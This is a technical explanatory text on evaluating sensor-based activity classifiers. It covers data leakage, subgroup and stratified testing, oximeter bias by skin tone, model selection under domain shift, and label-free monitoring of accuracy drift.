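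Choosing features before splitting the data can greatly inflate test results. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used blood samples from 59 people, each with 22,277 measurements of gene activity. Each person gave one sample, so nobody could be in both the training and test sets. When they picked the 50 measurements most strongly related to Parkinson's disease in the whole dataset and then divided the people, AUC was 99.8%. When they picked the 50 using only each training set, it was 71.1%. With so many measurements, some will match the test people's diagnoses by chance, and choosing with everyone's labels selects them. Picking the most variable measurements, which requires no labels, caused no inflation.

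Splitting the data by participant number can still put the same person in both the training and test sets. *IMU-Bench* reports that one public dataset lists the same person as participant 46 in the training set and participant 48 in the test set. Every model the researchers trained recognized that person's gestures best, with accuracies of 88% to 100%, compared with 38% to 88% for the other five test participants. The researchers also found that an earlier collection they had used for pretraining included unlabelled recordings of test participants. Pretraining on such recordings lets a model adapt to those people's signals, even without the correct labels.

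Repeating a subject-wise split may not produce a new division of people. GroupKFold, a splitting tool in the Python library scikit-learn, assigns people to folds by how much data they have. Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled the rows ten times and got the same division each time, so the ten repeats provided no more information about new people than one would have.

In *BenchHAR*, classifiers did better on new people when the training data included others from the same study. Leaving out a whole dataset removes that advantage. This requires several datasets, and the score depends heavily on which ones are used.

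For a later-period test, Platte and colleagues returned to the mine after 34 months and tested their unchanged models on new recordings. On the 42 locations they could still reach, 95% of the models from 299 repeated training runs had a precision of at least about 39%, or 16.5 times the chance level. Some of what the models had learned about the mine therefore still applied, but the phone and the walker were also new, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. The original markers were gone, and the researchers reconstructed their positions from plans and landmarks. Some of the apparent errors may come from boundaries that had moved, a form of concept shift.

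A prospective trial comes closest to actual use. The developer fixes the classifier, its threshold and all its processing, then recruits intended users and collects labels by independent means. A few weeks may be enough for common activities, but not for rare events such as falls. Bagalà and colleagues estimated about one fall per thousand days of monitoring. At that rate, a trial with 100 people wearing a detector for 30 days would record about three falls, far too few to measure sensitivity, although the trial would be long enough to count false alarms.

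## How should results be broken down by condition?

Even with the right split, testers often report only one average over everyone in the test set. A stair detector that fails for people with walking frames can have a high average if only two participants use them. To find such a failure, testers need a stratified test, in which they decide which conditions might matter, include enough people in each, and report the results separately.

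The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guideline for devices that contain trained models, the FDA asks for results by subgroup because good performance in some groups can hide poor performance in others. The guideline's recommendations are not binding, but most make sense outside medicine too.

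### A stratified test, step by step

Suppose a company wants to test a phone app that detects stair climbing. It could proceed as follows.

1. Describe the intended use. "Adults of any age, using their own phones, carried however they like" is specific enough to recruit for, and "everyday use" is not.
2. List the factors that could change the signal or the labels. Age, a walking stick, the phone's position and its model can all change the signal. The rule for level steps on a landing changes the labels.
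3. Choose the conditions. Pick the factors most likely to matter, divide each into a few levels, and write down how to assign people to them.
4. Sample each condition on purpose. Set a quota for each and keep recruiting until it is full. An open call for volunteers at a university would mostly bring in students.
5. Fix the measures and the minimum results before running the classifier on the test data. For example, sensitivity must be at least 80% in every condition.
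6. Report every condition, including those that fell short, with the number of people, the uncertainty and the number of recordings left out.

The FDA suggests considering breakdowns by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site, equipment brand and, where relevant, the user's skill. It also recommends comparing the minimum acceptable result with the lower confidence limit instead of the estimate itself. For example, an estimated sensitivity of 82% with a 95% confidence interval from 76% to 88% does not show that sensitivity is at least 80%.

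*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) points out that reporting results by group is simple in principle but involves many choices, some of which affect the results. Age brackets are one such choice. Suppose the app detects 90% of stair windows for people aged 65 to 79 and 50% for people aged 80 and over. If the younger group supplies four-fifths of the stair windows, the sensitivity for "65 and over" is 82%, and the app meets its minimum.

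Discarded recordings can also distort the results. The FDA describes two imaginary skin-disease detectors that use the same model on phone photographs, one of which rejects more pictures as "low quality". That detector may look more accurate because it has rejected the difficult cases. If a test has 900 easy photographs, which the model gets right 95% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it gets right half the time, a detector that accepts them all is right 90.5% of the time. One that rejects 80 of the hard ones is right 94.0% of the time on the rest. The FDA suggests also calculating a worst case, in which every rejected picture counts as an error. This lowers the second detector's accuracy to 86.5%.

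### How many people does each condition need?

Thousands of windows do not make a result precise if they come from a few people. If the app works badly for somebody's gait, it will probably misclassify many of their windows, so each further window from that person adds less information than one from somebody new.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. Let m be the number of windows per person and r the correlation between the app's being right on one window and its being right on another from the same person. Then

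effective sample size = number of people × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 30 people, 200 windows each and a correlation of 0.1, the test has 6,000 windows, but the denominator is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so they carry about as much information as 287 independent windows. Even a correlation of 0.1 means that, at an average accuracy of 80%, people's individual accuracies have a standard deviation of nearly 13 points.

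If the app is right on 80% of these windows, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 287), or 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is 4.6 points. Treating all 6,000 windows as independent would give a margin of one point.

Recording more people helps more than recording each person for longer. With 20 windows from each of 30 people, the effective sample size is 207. More windows from the same people cannot raise it above 300, but doubling the number of people, still with 20 windows each, raises it to 414.

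The tester seldom knows the correlation beforehand. The bootstrap, which the FDA lists among suitable methods, does not require it. The tester draws 30 people at random from the 30 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the accuracy from all of their windows. After a few thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. The tester must draw whole people, because drawing single windows would again give a margin of one point.

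Rare errors need a different calculation. If a detector misses none of n independent falls, the upper 95% bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. This is because a detector with miss rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of missing none, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A detector that caught all 30 falls by 30 different people could still miss up to about 10% of falls. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent falls without a miss. If several falls come from the same person, a test with no misses gives no way to estimate how strongly the results for that person are correlated, so it is safer to let n be the number of people.

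The usual formula for the standard error fails here because, with no misses, it gives √(0 × 1 / 30) = 0, as if the result were certain. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the same problem in tests for differences between groups. When a small group's rate is close to 0% or 100%, the formula understates the uncertainty, so testers too often find differences that don't exist. The paper proposes a Bayesian test for small groups to correct this.

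### Estimating accuracy for a new use

Results by condition can be combined to fit a particular group of users, just as the sensitivities for separate activities could be combined to fit a courier's day:

expected accuracy = sum over conditions of (share of use × accuracy)

standard error = √(sum over conditions of (share of use² × standard error²))

The second formula assumes that different people took part in each condition. If the same people took part in several, their results are correlated, and the bootstrap is a simpler way to get the standard error.

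Suppose a company tests two stair detectors, A and B, with the phone in a trouser pocket, in the hand and in a bag. Each position has its own 30 participants, with 200 windows per person and a within-person correlation of 0.1, as before. One customer makes an app for hikers, who nearly always keep the phone in a pocket, and another makes one for commuters, who often carry it in a bag.

| | Pocket | Hand | Bag | Expected accuracy, A | Expected accuracy, B |
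|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 95% | 80% | 62% | – | – |
| Accuracy of B | 88% | 85% | 78% | – | – |
| Hikers' use | 85% | 10% | 5% | 91.9% | 87.2% |
| Commuters' use | 30% | 30% | 40% | 77.3% | 83.1% |

Detector A is better for the hikers by 4.7 points, and B is better for the commuters by 5.8. For the hikers, the standard errors are 1.1 points for A and 1.6 for B. For the commuters, they are 1.4 and 1.3. If the errors of A and B were independent, the 95% margins for the two differences would be just under four points, so both differences are probably real. Since both detectors classify the same windows, the company can get more accurate margins by calculating the difference between A and B for each person and finding the standard error of those differences. This removes much of the variation that arises because some people are harder to classify than others.

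The shares are estimates too. If ten percentage points of the commuters' use moved from the pocket to the bag, A would lose 3.3 points and B only 1.0. A small survey of how commuters carry their phones might therefore be more useful to the company than further tests of the detectors.

This calculation needs a measured accuracy for every condition, and the only way to get one for an untested condition is to test the detector there. If 10% of the commuters' use turned out to be with the phone strapped to the upper arm, and the rest were divided as before, Detector B's expected accuracy could be anywhere from 74.8%, if it is always wrong on the arm, to 84.8%, if it is always right.

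Reweighting also can't correct for changes inside a condition. The bags in the test might have been small handbags held close to the body, whereas most commuters carry backpacks. The 78% would then have been measured on the wrong kind of bag, and changing the shares won't fix that. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the American student data, where the condition "students at this university" stayed the same while the pandemic changed how the students lived.

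### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

When a tester compares results for many groups, the lowest result is usually partly due to bad luck. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time in every one of 20 groups, and the tester has 50 independent cases from each. On average, the worst group will appear to have an accuracy of about 81.5% and the best about 97%, a 15-point gap due entirely to chance.

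Confidence intervals for each group do not solve this by themselves, because each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value. With 20 groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. A simple correction is to use 99.75% intervals, which keep the chance of any miss to at most 5% but are about one and a half times as wide. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) mentions a more refined method by Cherian and Candès, which uses a bootstrap to set bounds for many groups at once. Another solution is to collect new data from the group that did worst. If its result was partly bad luck, the new result will probably be closer to the average.

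Pooling information across groups reduces the noise without new data. The tester moves each group's result part of the way towards the overall average, and moves the noisiest results furthest:

pooled result = average + (group result − average) × V / (V + E²)

V is the variance of the true accuracies across groups, which the tester estimates from all the results together, and E is the standard error of the group's own result. Suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, so V is 9. With 50 cases and an accuracy near 90%, E² is 18. The pooled result for a group that scored 82% is then 90 − 8 × 9/(9 + 18), or 87.3%.

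A regression can extend this to groups that share a characteristic. To estimate the accuracy for women over 80 who carry the phone in a bag, it can use data from other women, other people over 80 and other people with bags. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that such a method can give reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *Model-based metrics* (2021) found that pooled estimates for small groups are often more accurate than separate ones and tend to have much narrower confidence intervals.

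But pooling also moves the estimate for a group that really is badly served towards the average. If the app fails only for women over 80 with bags, pooling will make it look more reliable for them than it is. *Model-based metrics* also warns that the estimates for different groups become correlated, and that errors in the recorded characteristics can make the model wrong. It seems best to publish the separate results alongside the pooled ones and to retest any small group where the two differ widely.

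### Combinations of conditions

Some failures appear only when two conditions occur together. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. In two existing collections of test photographs, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so the researchers built a new collection balanced by sex and skin type. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

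Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University site, gives rounded error rates for all four groups. Among people with darker skin, the rate was 35% for women and 12% for men. Among people with lighter skin, it was 7% for women and under 1% for men. If a system with these rates were tested on equal numbers from each group, the highest error rate in a breakdown by sex alone would be 21%, for women. In a breakdown by skin type alone, it would be 23.5%, for people with darker skin. Only a breakdown by both would show the 35% rate for darker-skinned women. The system's overall error rate would be about 14% on this balanced collection, but only about 7% on a collection with 86.2% lighter-skinned people and equal numbers of men and women.

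Two factors with two levels each give four groups, which is manageable. Five factors with three levels each, such as age group, walking ability, phone position, phone model and type of building, give 243 combinations. Testing 30 different people in each would take 7,290 participants.

Some of these factors are fixed for each participant, while others can be varied. The same person can climb the same stairs with the phone in a pocket, in the hand and in a bag, but testing different ages requires different people. If only age and walking ability are fixed, they define nine groups, and 270 participants could cover every combination of factors if each was willing to repeat the test under 27 sets of circumstances. A tester can shorten each person's testing by assigning them only some of the 27.

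Pairwise coverage needs far fewer participants. It requires only that every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of every other factor. The five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 90 pairs of levels. Each test combination covers ten of these, and a well-chosen set of eleven combinations covers all 90. With 30 people per combination, that makes 330 participants.

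The eleven combinations will include every pair of levels that causes trouble together, such as old age and a phone in a bag. If one combination does badly, the tester still has to run more tests to find out which of its ten pairs is responsible. Many failures that need three levels at once will go unnoticed, since the eleven combinations include at most 110 of the 270 possible triples.

The third approach is to choose combinations by risk. The tester picks those that are common in use, would do the most harm if the classifier failed, or are likely to fail for a physical reason. For example, someone with a walking frame keeps both hands on it, so a watch on the wrist records little of the usual arm swing. The combination of frame and watch should have its own group of participants even if few users have a frame. This approach finds only failures that somebody thought of. With a limited budget,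 a sensible plan would be to use a pairwise set for general coverage and larger samples for the few combinations that look most dangerous.

### Skin tone and pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment also absorbs light. In January 2026, BMJ Group described the largest study of home oximeters so far, which found that they gave higher readings for patients with darker skin. A doctor or patient relying on these readings might miss a dangerously low oxygen level.

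Under the FDA's 2013 guidance, an oximeter's root mean square error had to be within 3 percentage points. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so it combines constant bias with random scatter and can hide a large bias in one group. Suppose the readings scatter by 1.5 points for everyone, are right on average for three-quarters of the participants, and are 4 points too high on average for the other quarter. The mean square error is 0.75 × 1.5² + 0.25 × (1.5² + 4²) = 6.25, and its square root is 2.5. The oximeter passes, although for a quarter of the participants it would typically show an oxygen level of 87% as 91%.

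The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guideline, recommends a stratified test that would catch this. According to Medical Brief, it raises the number of participants from 10 to 150 and the share with dark skin from 15% to 25%. The FDA divides a ten-step scale of skin tone into three ranges, and each range must include at least a quarter of the participants. Each range must also be at least 40% men and at least 40% women, so that a difference between the sexes can't be mistaken for a difference between skin tones. Nobody who helped calibrate the device may take part.

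Each participant breathes air with less and less oxygen while the researchers compare the oximeter's readings with about 20 blood samples. To pass, the device needs an overall error below 3 points, as before. Its average bias must also differ by less than 3.5 points between any two skin-tone groups at oxygen levels from 70% to 85%, and by less than 1.5 points above 85%. A further check uses a colour measurement of the skin at the sensor. The manufacturer must show each result with statistical confidence and account for every reading, including failed ones.

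The colour measurement is needed because judging skin tone by eye is unreliable. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* found that, among 34 participants, a commonly used visual scale often classified people as darkly pigmented when a colour measurement did not. Such errors mix the groups and usually make the difference between them look smaller.

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) shows how much the choice of criterion can matter. The researchers tested 34 oximeters on groups of at least 24 people. With 24 participants, 22 of the devices met the 2013 limit on overall error, but only one met the criteria the researchers expected the FDA to adopt. Only eleven of the 34 read higher in people with darker skin, so failing those criteria does not mean a device is biased. A fair device can fail because the margin of error in a small group is too wide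 to show that it is fair, and more devices passed when the groups were larger. For 18 of the oximeters, the outcome depended on which participants the researchers included.

This supports the FDA's larger sample, but testing 150 people does not show how a device performs in conditions that the test leaves out. The participants are healthy adults in a laboratory, and the draft excludes people with uneven skin tone at the sensor. Many hospital patients are cold or have poor circulation, which weakens the signal. The draft recommends a separate bench test with a simulator for devices sold for use with weak signals, but a simulator has no skin, so this test cannot show how accuracy with weak signals varies by skin tone.

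### Average or worst group?

A developer who has results for every condition still needs a rule for choosing between classifiers. The expected average is the natural choice when each condition's share of use is known and all errors are about equally serious, because the classifier with the highest average should make the most correct decisions. But small groups barely affect the average. If 1% of users have walking frames, a detector that never works for them lowers its average by at most one percentage point.

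Choosing a detector by its worst group protects those users, and it also protects a developer who doesn't know how common each condition will be. Expected accuracy is a weighted average of the results by condition, so for any mix of the tested conditions it can't be lower than the worst result. Detector B is right 78% of the time with the phone in a bag and more often in the other two positions, so its expected accuracy is at least 78% for any mix of the three. Detector A's could be as low as 62%.

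Choosing a classifier by its worst result can lower accuracy for other users. Choosing B because of its result in bags would lower accuracy by 4.7 points for the hikers, who hardly ever use bags. The worst result is also noisy, and it tends to fall as the tester divides people into smaller groups, even if the classifier stays the same. In some conditions no classifier could do well, for example because people disagree about the correct label, and a developer who concentrates on these may neglect conditions where improvement is possible.

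Official evaluations often use several measures side by side. In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that most face recognition algorithms were less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, now gives results for each algorithm by region of birth, age and sex. One table covers false matches, in which the algorithm matches the faces of two different people. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that false matches occur in three of every 100,000 pairs overall, then calculates the rate for all 50 combinations of five regions, five age groups and two sexes. The table lists the best rate, the worst, the ratio between them and the ratio of the worst to the average.

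The ratio of the worst group's false match rate to the best group's is easy to understand but unstable. If the best group has one false match in a million pairs, a second would halve the ratio. The ratio of the worst group's rate to the average is steadier. Neither ratio shows how common false matches are, so readers also need the rates themselves. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that gaps between groups and average errors were both falling in the newest algorithms for age estimation, a related task that NIST also tests.

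A developer can meet a limit on the gap between groups by making the classifier worse for the groups it serves best. A classifier that is right 84% of the time for everyone has no gap, but it is less accurate for both groups than one that is right 95% of the time for one group and 85% for the other. The FDA's oximeter draft reduces this risk by limiting the overall error as well as the gap.

For most products, it seems a reasonable compromise to require a minimum result in every condition, then choose the classifier with the best expected average among those that pass. With a minimum of 75%, detector A would fail because of its result in bags. The company could then offer the hikers B, retrain A on data from bags, or sell A for use in pockets and hands only. The FDA similarly notes that poor results in a subgroup may narrow the population for which a device is intended. Restricting where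 people can carry a phone is a minor nuisance, but restricting a device by age or skin tone leaves some people without one they can rely on.

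## Which validation data should choose the model?

A developer usually trains many versions of a classifier and releases one. The versions may differ in training method, in settings such as the learning rate, or only in how long they trained. The developer chooses among them by comparing their accuracy on validation data, labelled data kept out of both training and the final test. In a leave-one-domain-out test, the final test data comes from a new domain, but the validation data usually comes from the same domains as the training data. The final score is then a fair estimate of the chosen version's accuracy in the new domain, but the developer may have rejected a version that works better there.

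### Training methods and selection methods

Researchers call the training domains the source domains and the new one the target. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the source data and minimizes the average error on it. Domain generalization methods also train without target data, but they change this procedure in ways that are meant to help the classifier learn patterns that also hold in the target. For example, GroupDRO gives more weight to the source domains with the largest errors, VREx penalizes differences in error between domains, and CORAL trains the network to produce features with similar means and covariances in every domain.

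Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe three ways to choose among the trained versions.

- Source-domain validation holds back part of each source domain and picks the version that is most accurate on these parts combined. It assumes that the target resembles the sources.
- Held-out-domain selection trains each version several times, leaving out a different source domain each time, and averages the accuracies on the omitted domains. The developer then retrains the best version on all the source domains. This assumes that the sources and the target all come from one wider population of domains.
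- Oracle selection picks the version that is most accurate on the target itself.

Oracle selection requires labels from the target, so a developer without them cannot use it. Researchers use it as an upper bound, because no other choice among the same versions can score higher when they choose and score on the same target data. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz choose on a fifth of the target data and score on the rest, and *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for time series, adds an oracle that combines source validation data with one evaluation on the target per training run.

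### New datasets and new sensor positions

Napoli and Borin ran over 410,000 experiments on activity recognition with phones. They combined thirteen training objectives (ERM and twelve alternatives) with four network designs, five ways of setting the initial weights and three optional structural changes. The target was either a new dataset or a new sensor position (shin, thigh, waist or upper arm) within a single dataset, with the same people, device and protocol.

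To measure how much two domains differ, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell which of the two a window came from. If it is right a share a of the time, then

separability = 2a − 1

with negative values counted as zero. A value of 0 means that the classifier cannot tell the domains apart, and 1 means that it always can. Separability averaged 0.912 when only the position changed, so the classifier was right about 96% of the time. When the dataset changed but the position stayed roughly the same, the average was 0.781, or about 89% right.

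The comparison rests on six pairs of positions, all from one dataset, and four pairs of datasets. High separability need not mean low accuracy, since two domains can differ in ways unrelated to the activities. Here, accuracy was also lower at new positions, where ordinary training was right about 48% of the time, compared with about 68% on new datasets. However, it had only three source domains to learn from when tested on new positions and five when tested on new datasets.

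Changing the training objective alone hardly helped. On new datasets, none of the twelve alternatives did significantly better than ordinary training, and several did significantly worse. At new positions, no difference was significant. Only ERM++, a refinement of ordinary training that includes averaging the network's weights, beat ordinary training in more than half of all runs (52.9%). Combinations did better. For example, ERM++ with a network that adapts its filters to each input gained 2.9 points on new datasets.

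The researchers evaluated each network every 100 steps over 10,000 steps of training, so each run had about 100 versions to choose from. With source validation, they chose the version most accurate on held-out people from the source domains, and with the oracle, the version most accurate on the target. The table shows the average gain over ordinary training for ten of the best combinations that changed the objective, the initial weights and the structure together.

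| Target | Gain with source validation | Gain with oracle | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset | 2.31 points | 4.31 points | 53% |
| New position | 2.00 points | 7.61 points | 26% |

Source validation tended to select later versions of a network than the oracle did. For one network design, it selected a version from about step 4,700 on average, compared with step 3,500 for the oracle. Late in training, a network can keep improving on the source domains while its accuracy on the target stalls or falls. The validation data came from people who were not in the training data, so splitting by subject does not prevent this when the datasets or positions are familiar.

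Some of the oracle's advantage is luck, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores favors versions that happened to score well. If 100 equally good versions had scores that varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best would appear about 2.5 points better than average. Versions from a single run resemble one another, so the effect here should be smaller. The gains with source validation may also be too high, because Napoli and Borin apparently ranked the combinations by target accuracy before averaging the top ten, which a developer without target labels couldn't do.

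### A gap of two points

*HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared sixteen methods, including ordinary training, on six datasets. It tested four kinds of shift: new people, new sensor positions, new datasets and later periods. Every method was run with both a convolutional network, which looks for short local patterns, and a transformer, which can relate distant parts of a window to one another.

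No method was best in every case. CORAL did best on new people in one dataset, while ordinary training did best at new sensor positions. The rankings also changed with the type of network. ERM++ came first among the convolutional networks but fourteenth among the transformers, while ANDMask, another domain generalization method, rose from fourteenth to the top three. A developer who chose a method based on results from one type of network could therefore have done badly with the other. Lu and colleagues tried only 20 settings per method, which may have disadvantaged methods that need careful tuning.

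Oracle selection raised accuracy by nearly two percentage points. It changed the ranking of the methods much less than changing the type of network did. With convolutional networks, for example, ERM++ ranked first under both selection rules, and ordinary training moved from eleventh to eighth.

This gap is a difference in accuracy, whereas the 53% and 26% are shares of a gain over ordinary training. Suppose method A gains 0.5 points with source validation and 2.5 with an oracle, and method B gains 4 and 6. Both lose two points through imperfect selection, but A recovers 20% of its possible gain and B recovers 67%. Napoli and Borin found gaps of 2.0 points for new datasets and 5.6 points for new positions.

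The two studies also used their oracles for different decisions. *HAROOD* used its oracle to choose settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, while Napoli and Borin used theirs to choose when to stop a training run. Most developers have to decide both, so neither study measures the whole loss.

### Does a held-out domain choose better?

Neither of these studies tested held-out-domain selection, so the evidence on it comes from other kinds of data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested all three selection methods on seven image datasets. The table shows ordinary training's average accuracy on new domains, with and without Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of coloured handwritten digits.

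| Selection method | All seven datasets | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Source-domain validation | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Held-out domain | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 70.7% |

Most of the held-out method's disadvantage comes from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains. Colour predicts the label in two of them and misleads in the third. With one domain as the target and another held out for selection, only one is left for training. Without this dataset, the two methods differ by less than a point, but the held-out method still has no advantage.

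Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, gave selection on held-out source domains a more favourable test. He designed a selection rule on two image datasets, then applied it unchanged to 14 new target domains from two other datasets. The rule shortlisted 16 of 64 settings by source validation, then picked the one with the best results on held-out source domains, with a penalty for uneven results. The average change in balanced accuracy, compared with source validation alone, was 0.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0). The rule did better on five targets and worse on nine. Its largest gain was 2.7 points and its largest loss 4.3, so the choice of rule mattered for individual targets, but neither rule was consistently better.

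A separate validation domain can help a great deal if it has shifted in the same direction as the target. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They added an input that copied the correct answer but was altered to be wrong for at most 20% of patients in the training domains, 50% in the validation domain and 90% in the target. With source validation, ordinary training had an AUC of 30.5% on the target, far worse than guessing, because the classifier relied on the copied answer. Selecting the model on the validation domain, where the copy was useless, raised the AUC to 67.8%. On the unmodified hospital data, selecting this way lowered the AUC slightly, from 87.9% to 87.1%.

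The researchers deliberately placed the validation domain between the training domains and the target. A developer can do this only with some idea of how the target will differ from the training data. For example, if a watch will be sold to older people, validation data from people in their sixties may help the developer choose a classifier for people in their eighties.

Choosing a version from source data alone requires some assumption about the target. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that no rule based only on source data can pick the most accurate version for every possible target. Suppose one version labels a certain window as stairs and another labels it as walking. In a target made up entirely of such windows, either label could be correct. The source data is the same in both cases, so any rule that relies on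 it alone will sometimes choose the wrong version. Real targets are rarely so extreme, but Teney, Oh and Lin (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which the versions that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. In such cases source validation will miss the best versions, and more source data won't help.

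Using a different measure on the source data can make the choice much worse. Liu and colleagues chose versions of a classifier by calibration error, which is low when the classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. On one image dataset, this method selected the untrained network in about 95% of runs. An untrained network gives every class a low probability and is right about as often as it predicts, so it is well calibrated despite being useless as a classifier. When they first limited the choice to versions within half a point of the best source accuracy, calibration on new domains improved slightly. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero.

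### Separate domains for choosing and for testing

Whichever rule the developer follows, they should not use the final test domain to choose the model, just as they should not use test subjects for tuning. The safest approach is to divide the domains into three groups: one for training, one for choosing the version and its threshold, and one that is not used until both are fixed.

The separate group is as important for choosing the threshold as for choosing the model. Suppose a fall detector's scores for ordinary movements are normally distributed, and the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of these movements in the source domains raise an alarm. If the scores in a new domain are higher by half a standard deviation, 3.4% of ordinary movements will raise an alarm. The detector may still rank falls above other movements just as well, so AUC could stay the same while false alarms more than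 triple. Testing the threshold on a shifted domain shows whether it should be higher.

The final group should contain several domains if possible. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends this because tuning a model to fit several test domains at once is usually harder than tuning it to fit one. That difficulty limits the damage if information about the test domains leaks into the choice of model. Testing on several domains also shows how much the score varies across new settings.

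Researchers who invent a selection rule also need to test it on datasets they didn't use to design it. Zaveri looked at target results on two datasets while designing his rule, so he needed the other two to test whether it worked.

### When there are few domains

Suppose a developer has six datasets and wants to compare 20 settings, testing on each dataset in turn. Source validation takes 6 × 20 = 120 training runs. Held-out-domain selection leaves out a second dataset within each round, which takes 6 × 5 × 20 = 600 runs, plus six to retrain the chosen settings. Half of the 600 are duplicates, because holding out dataset A for testing and B for selection leaves the same training data as the reverse. Reusing those runs reduces the total to 306.

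The loss of training data can be a bigger problem than the computing time. If one of four sensor positions is held out for testing and another for selection, each selection run trains on only two. The settings that work best with two positions may not be the best for the final classifier, which trains on more. *OoD-Bench* (2021) avoids held-out-domain selection for both reasons. Where it can, it uses one fixed validation domain that matches neither the training data nor the test data. This avoids repeated training, but the choice of model then depends on how that one domain differs from the others.

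A developer who can hold out only one domain should save it for the final test. The studies above found no dependable benefit from choosing a model on a held-out domain, and choosing on the test domain makes the final score too optimistic. The developer can instead choose the model using source-domain data from people not in the training set, and check the threshold on source recordings with artificial shifts, such as rotated axes.

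Collecting a few labels from the target may be better still. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons in practice would be to label a small set of them. Similarly, a company that plans to sell a shin-worn sensor could recruit 40 people to wear one, use data from 20 of them to choose the version and threshold, and keep the other 20 for the final test.

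## Can a drop in accuracy be noticed in use without labels?

After release, a developer may receive millions of inputs and hardly any labels, because nobody records whether each wearer really climbed the stairs. Unlabelled inputs can show that something has changed, but the developer can't conclude anything about accuracy from them without adding an assumption.

### The same recordings with two possible accuracies

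Suppose a classifier labels 700 of a new user's windows as walking and 300 as stairs. In 100 of those 300, the user is taking level steps on a landing. If all the other labels are right, accuracy is 100% when such steps count as stairs and 90% when they count as walking. The recordings and the classifier's labels and probabilities are the same in both cases. Any formula that uses only these gives the same accuracy estimate for both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

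The heavy-footed walker poses the same problem without any change of definition. In general,

accuracy = sum over all inputs of P(X) × P(the classifier's label is correct | X)

Unlabelled data reveals only the first factor, so every method has to assume something about the second. The methods for estimating a new mix of activities, for example, assume that each activity still produces the same signals.

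### Comparing recent data with a reference

One family of methods looks for changes in the inputs or in the classifier's scores. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. The monitor stores a reference set of scores from a period when the classifier worked well, and it keeps a sliding window of the most recent scores. For every value x, it calculates the share of scores at or below x in each set. The statistic is the largest difference between the two shares:

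D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.3 but only 65% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.25.

A monitor that recalculates D with every new input makes thousands of comparisons, so some values of D will be large by chance. To limit false alarms, the developer can run the monitor on many streams of data that contain no shift, record the largest D in each, and set the alarm threshold above nearly all of these values.

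This method assumes that harmful changes alter the distribution and harmless ones don't. With accelerometer readings, it detects a phone turned upside down, because gravity then has the opposite sign on one axis. It misses a new rule for labelling landings, which doesn't change the readings. It can also raise needless alarms, for example when someone climbs more stairs than before.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

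If a classifier's probabilities match how often it is right, its average confidence equals its accuracy. They seldom match exactly, so *REFIT* (Tang, 2026) uses an adjusted estimate called average thresholded confidence. The developer runs the classifier on labelled windows held out from training. If it gets 900 of 1,000 right, the developer picks the threshold that its confidence exceeds on exactly 900 of them. In use, the estimated accuracy is the share of new windows on which the classifier's confidence exceeds that threshold. If it does so on 780 of 1,000, the estimate is 78%.

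This assumes that confidence is related to correctness in the same way as before. The earlier example with two streams shows how badly this assumption can fail. With both sensors working, the fused classifier's average confidence is 98.7%, the same as its accuracy. When the second sensor works loose and produces only noise, average confidence falls to 89%, while accuracy falls to 67.3%. A confidence monitor would detect this shift but greatly underestimate the loss of accuracy. When the second sensor sticks at its usual reading for stairs, average confidence rises to 99.3% while accuracy falls to 50.1%. The monitor would miss this fault, but a check of the raw data would find it at once because the second sensor's readings no longer vary.

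### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The third approach runs two or more classifiers on the same windows and counts how often they agree. Suppose two classifiers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right a share a of the time, and they make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If they agree on 82% of windows, each is right 90% of the time. If agreement falls to 68%, accuracy has fallen to 80%. (Two classifiers that were each right only 10% of the time would also agree on 82% of windows, so the developer has to assume that they are right more often than not.)

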